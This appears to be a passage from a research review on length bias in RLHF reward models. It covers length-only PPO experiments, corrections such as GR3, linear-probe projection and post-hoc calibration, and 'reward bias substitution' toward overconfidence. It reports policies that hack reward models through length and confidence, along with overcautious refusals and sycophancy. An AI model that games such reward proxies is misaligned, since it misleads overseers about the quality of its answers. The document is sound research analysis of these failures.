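In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) addressed length bias in the training data by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers, either changing the length while keeping the meaning or changing the content while keeping the length. Balancing can only select from existing pairs, in which length and content usually change together.

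They started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and checked whether a reward model would change its choice when only the length changed. In 47.43% of the pairs they tested, it did so in more than half of the comparisons. They had selected pairs where length could have played a role, so this figure is not an estimate for preference data in general.

Kim and colleagues added about 412,000 new training pairs of two kinds. The first kind came from cases where the model scored a long answer A higher than a shorter answer B, but scored B higher once A was cut to B's length. They paired the shortened A with B and labeled B as preferred. The second kind paired an answer with a worse version of the same length.

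They then ran PPO on a three-billion-parameter model and measured its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers. The win rate was 37.18% with the new reward model and 18.97% with the standard one, while average length fell 45%, from 2,048 to 1,118. Their version of ODIN produced slightly shorter answers still, but its win rate was 12.19%, below the SFT model's 16.97%.

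These gains are harder to interpret because the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 50.6%, about the same as guessing. On pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The correction seems to have removed a strong preference for length without making the model good at recognizing quality, at least on these tests. The new labels also came from changes in a reward model's choices rather than from people.

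### GR3: multiplying instead of subtracting

At the reinforcement learning stage, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, revisited the length penalty. Their method, GR3, works with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. Instead of adding or subtracting a length term, it multiplies each reward:

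R′ = R · 1 / (1 + α · len / mean length of the group)

An additive penalty lets the policy raise its reward without improving quality, because even a useless answer scores better if it is shorter. In their experiments, answers rapidly got shorter and also got worse at every penalty strength they tried. With multiplication, an answer whose reward is close to zero gains almost nothing by being shorter, while a good answer gains more. Using the group average instead of the fixed target N also avoids a larger penalty on prompts that need long answers.

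For chat training they set α to 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average-length one. This small difference can still matter because GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. When several answers are about equally good, length can determine which ranks higher.

They tested GR3 on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off, using a reward model from 2025. These are the results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts:

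| Training | Mean length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,171 | 77.2 |
| GRPO | 2,343 | 90.6 |
| GR3 | 1,178 | 92.8 |

The score does not correct for length, so any preference for longer answers would have helped GRPO. GR3 still scored higher with answers half as long. The result was similar for the smaller Qwen3-4B, although its answers grew from 1,139 tokens to 1,377 under GR3, compared with 2,374 under GRPO.

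This result is much better than the 2023 length penalty's, but the model, reward model and training algorithm also changed, so the new formula may not account for all of the improvement. GRPO doubled answer length, which shows that the newer reward model still encouraged longer answers. GR3 leaves that reward model unchanged and limits how far the policy can exploit it.

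## What length shows about reward hacking

If a reward model mostly scores length, PPO should do nearly as well with a reward that measures length alone. Singhal and colleagues tested this by dropping the reward model and scoring each answer with

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1. The reward falls in a straight line on either side, reaching 0 for an empty answer or one twice the target length. They set L to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The 2023 version gives 200 for Stack, probably a misprint, since the SFT model already averaged 203 tokens there and the run ended at 252.

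They compared this with two variants. One removed the KL penalty. The other skipped reinforcement learning and took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model. The table gives each method's win rate over the SFT model, with mean length in tokens in parentheses.

| Setting | Standard PPO | Length-only PPO | Length-only PPO without KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
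| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward in every setting. On WebGPT it did so with answers about half as long.

### What the length-only experiment rules out

The WebGPT and RLCD results count against the explanation that the judges simply prefer longer answers. The longest-of-eight answers were longer than those from length-only PPO, but they did little or no better than ordinary SFT answers. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer, but it lowered the win rate. Training for length must therefore have changed something about the answers besides their length.

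Singhal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so it increases divergence more than a fuller description does. Adding relevant detail may therefore lengthen an output with the smallest penalty.

The judges could still be biased toward length. The longest of eight random samples may often ramble, and judges could mark it down for that while still giving it credit for length. On Stack, the comparison can't separate these explanations because every method produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time.

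Two policies can have similar win rates over the SFT model and still differ in quality. In the 2023 version's direct comparison, length-only PPO beat standard PPO 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD but only 43% on Stack. Elsewhere in the paper, a 46% win rate on Stack was significantly below 50%. The standard PPO policy on Stack therefore seems to have learned something from the learned reward that it would not have learned from length alone, which fits Stack's larger non-length reward gain.

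Singhal and colleagues also built some human judgment into the length-only reward by choosing target lengths that let answers grow without becoming too long. A learned reward model has no such built-in limit.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Singhal and colleagues discuss their results in terms of reward hacking and over-optimization, while Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) invoke Goodhart in *Reward Bias Substitution* for a related failure that can follow an attempt to correct a reward model.

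The law fits the length result fairly well. Length is a weak measure of quality in the preference data, where the longer answer wins somewhat more than half the time. PPO then makes length a target through the reward model. In all three settings, the final policy's answers were longer on average than those in its preference data: 230 tokens against 169 on WebGPT, 257 against 236 on Stack, and 94 against 45 on RLCD.

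These averages don't show where extra length stops being useful, because the data must also contain some answers longer than average. A better hint comes from the WebGPT experiment, where the length-only policy nearly tied with the standard policy in the judges' comparisons while averaging 118 tokens instead of 230.

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. In more severe cases, optimization makes answers worse. Singhal and colleagues cite earlier work in which human preference rose briefly, then fell as the reward model's score kept increasing. In their own experiments, the judges still preferred the PPO policy to the SFT model, but the policy's reward rose far more than it would have if its answers had stayed the same length.

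### When a preference for length is legitimate

Singhal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that outputs of the right length are often more informative and useful, so they did not treat all of the length effect as an error. They also wrote that the length-only experiment did not necessarily show that the preference judgments were flawed.

Hu and colleagues (2025), cited by Fein and colleagues, try to separate these two effects by dividing the quality of an answer into its desirability and the amount of information it contains. On this account, some of the correlation between length and reward reflects useful content, so removing the whole correlation would overcorrect.

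There is some evidence that correcting for length can introduce other errors. Lamparth and colleagues describe experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) with length balancing and with a two-headed reward model like ODIN. Both methods reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

The revised version of Singhal's paper concludes more than the first. The first version calls length a "vehicle" for analyzing where RLHF succeeds and fails. The revision concludes that current reward models capture only shallow aspects of human preferences. It also omits the direct comparisons between length-only and standard PPO, including the 43% result on Stack, which counts most against this conclusion.

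The stronger claim is reasonable for WebGPT, where the reward model barely beat the length heuristic. It is too strong for RLCD, where the reward model beat the heuristic by a wide margin, and for Stack, where more than half of the reward gain did not depend on length.

### Testing newer reward models on mathematics

Fein and colleagues used a narrower definition of length bias that avoids much of this dispute. Under their definition, a reward model can take length into account as long as extra words don't make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

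Their grade-school math problems suit this definition because a solution can be padded and still be correct. The correct and incorrect solutions came from 100 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each problem and had similar average lengths. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded.

All five reward models failed this test to a statistically significant degree. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, favored padding and did no better than chance unless the correct solution was padded. Several newer ones penalized padding. A mild penalty is defensible, since people often dislike padding, but it shouldn't lead a reward model to choose a wrong answer.

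Lamparth and colleagues took ordinary chat prompts and measured the correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to each. It averaged between −0.06 and 0.17 for the five models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of the 2023 study. Three of the four newer models still gave slightly higher rewards to longer answers. The comparison with 2023 is rough. The old DeBERTa model also averaged only 0.17, so part of the difference probably comes from the prompts and answers used.

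### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction works on the reward model's internal state and needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged this list over the padded correct solutions and over the concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

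h′ = h − (p · h) p

In many reward models the final step is linear, so that R = w · h + b for some weights w and constant b. The corrected reward is then

R′ = R − (p · h)(w · p)

The factor w · p is positive if the model rewards verbosity and negative if it penalizes verbosity, so the same procedure can correct both errors. A length penalty would worsen the bias against verbosity.

The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to chat prompts, and the correction raised the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers for four of the five models.

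This method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. Removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with users whether they were right or wrong. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are correlated with quality and with one another, so correcting one may shift the bias elsewhere.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call this redirection reward bias substitution. They looked for it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and one of the newer reward models, using the modified reward

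R′ = R − c · len/100

They ran 600 training steps with c set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated each run with four random seeds. To measure confidence, they asked the model trivia questions and had it state the probability that its answer was correct.

| Measure | Before training | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
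| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But at its highest setting, the model became more confident while getting many more trivia questions wrong. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were correct. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

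The proposed explanation is that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, and a length penalty adds a second incentive to drop hedges because hedging takes words. This accounts for the rise in confidence, but it is less clear why accuracy also fell, and by 15 percentage points when confidence rose by only four. The additive penalty may simply have damaged the model, as it did in the GR3 experiments.

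Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence or whether it refused more questions. The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Miao and colleagues (2025) tried a PPO length penalty like Singhal's on three newer models. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. They gave examples of this problem but did not measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common.

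### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The policy then writes new answers, and what it writes depends on where it started. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward R has

π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ)

Two developers could use the same reward model, get the same test scores and still end up with different results because their SFT models differ.

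Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple mathematical example. Suppose every answer has a length, a confidence level and a quality, each measured on a scale with variance 1. The reward model adds the three together, and a correction removes length from the sum. If the starting policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

change in confidence = −ρ_LC / λ

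change in quality = −ρ_LQ / λ

where ρ_LC and ρ_LQ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting policy's answers. If its longer answers tend to be more hedged, ρ_LC is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its longer answers tend to be better, ρ_LQ is positive and quality falls. Both happened in the GRPO experiment.

Different correlations give four main outcomes:

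| | Other shallow features stay the same | Another shallow feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

All four can produce identical scores on a fixed test set, even one with perfect quality ratings, because the test set does not depend on the starting policy. To tell them apart, developers have to examine answers from policies trained with and without the correction and measure other features as well as quality.

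The proof shows that test scores can be misleading, not that they usually are. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results after PPO. Such scores are useful, but they aren't enough to show that a correction worked.

### A second look at post-hoc calibration

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose a correction that needs only a batch of answers and their scores. They assume each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length. They fit a smooth curve of reward against length, giving nearby lengths more weight at each point, and subtract the curve from the scores. On RewardBench, this raised the average performance of 33 reward models by 3.11 points.

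The method assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average. If longer answers really are better, subtracting the curve removes some of the reward they deserve.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested calibration on five reward models by having each choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all chat answers, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three models that had slightly favored longer answers now favored shorter ones.

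This can happen because the overall correlation also reflects differences between prompts. Some prompts may lead to answers that are both longer and higher-scoring, which would make the fitted curve too steep for comparing answers to a single prompt. But a reward model choosing the best of 64 answers only compares answers to the same prompt.

The effects on quality were small and mixed. The length-controlled win rate improved for two of the five reward models, worsened for two and hardly changed for one. One of the models that worsened also lost 3.6 points of accuracy on math problems. The linear-probe correction did better overall, but it also made one model worse. Lamparth and Fein are authors on both the re-test and the linear-probe method, and they did not tune the calibration for each reward model.

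### How the survey classifies length balancing

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and policies. None reported enough evidence to certify a successful correction. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the re-test. Twelve others reported improvements but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on quality.

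Singhal's paper is among the five because length balancing on RLCD produced a policy that won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. The survey classifies this result as either overcorrection or harmful bias substitution, since the study did not measure other shallow features. It classifies the 57% win rate on Stack as a success that may be contaminated.

These labels use the simulated win rate as a measure of quality. On RLCD, the balanced policy's answers were 82 tokens long, against 94 for standard PPO, so the judges' preference for longer answers, if they have one, could explain part of the loss.

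The survey includes another test of length balancing on WebGPT, where Singhal and colleagues had not run PPO. When Bu and colleagues repeated the balancing, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, compared with 8.9 in the original study. They then ran PPO, and the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 for their SFT model. A GPT-4o judge preferred these answers in 25% of comparisons and the alternative in 45%.
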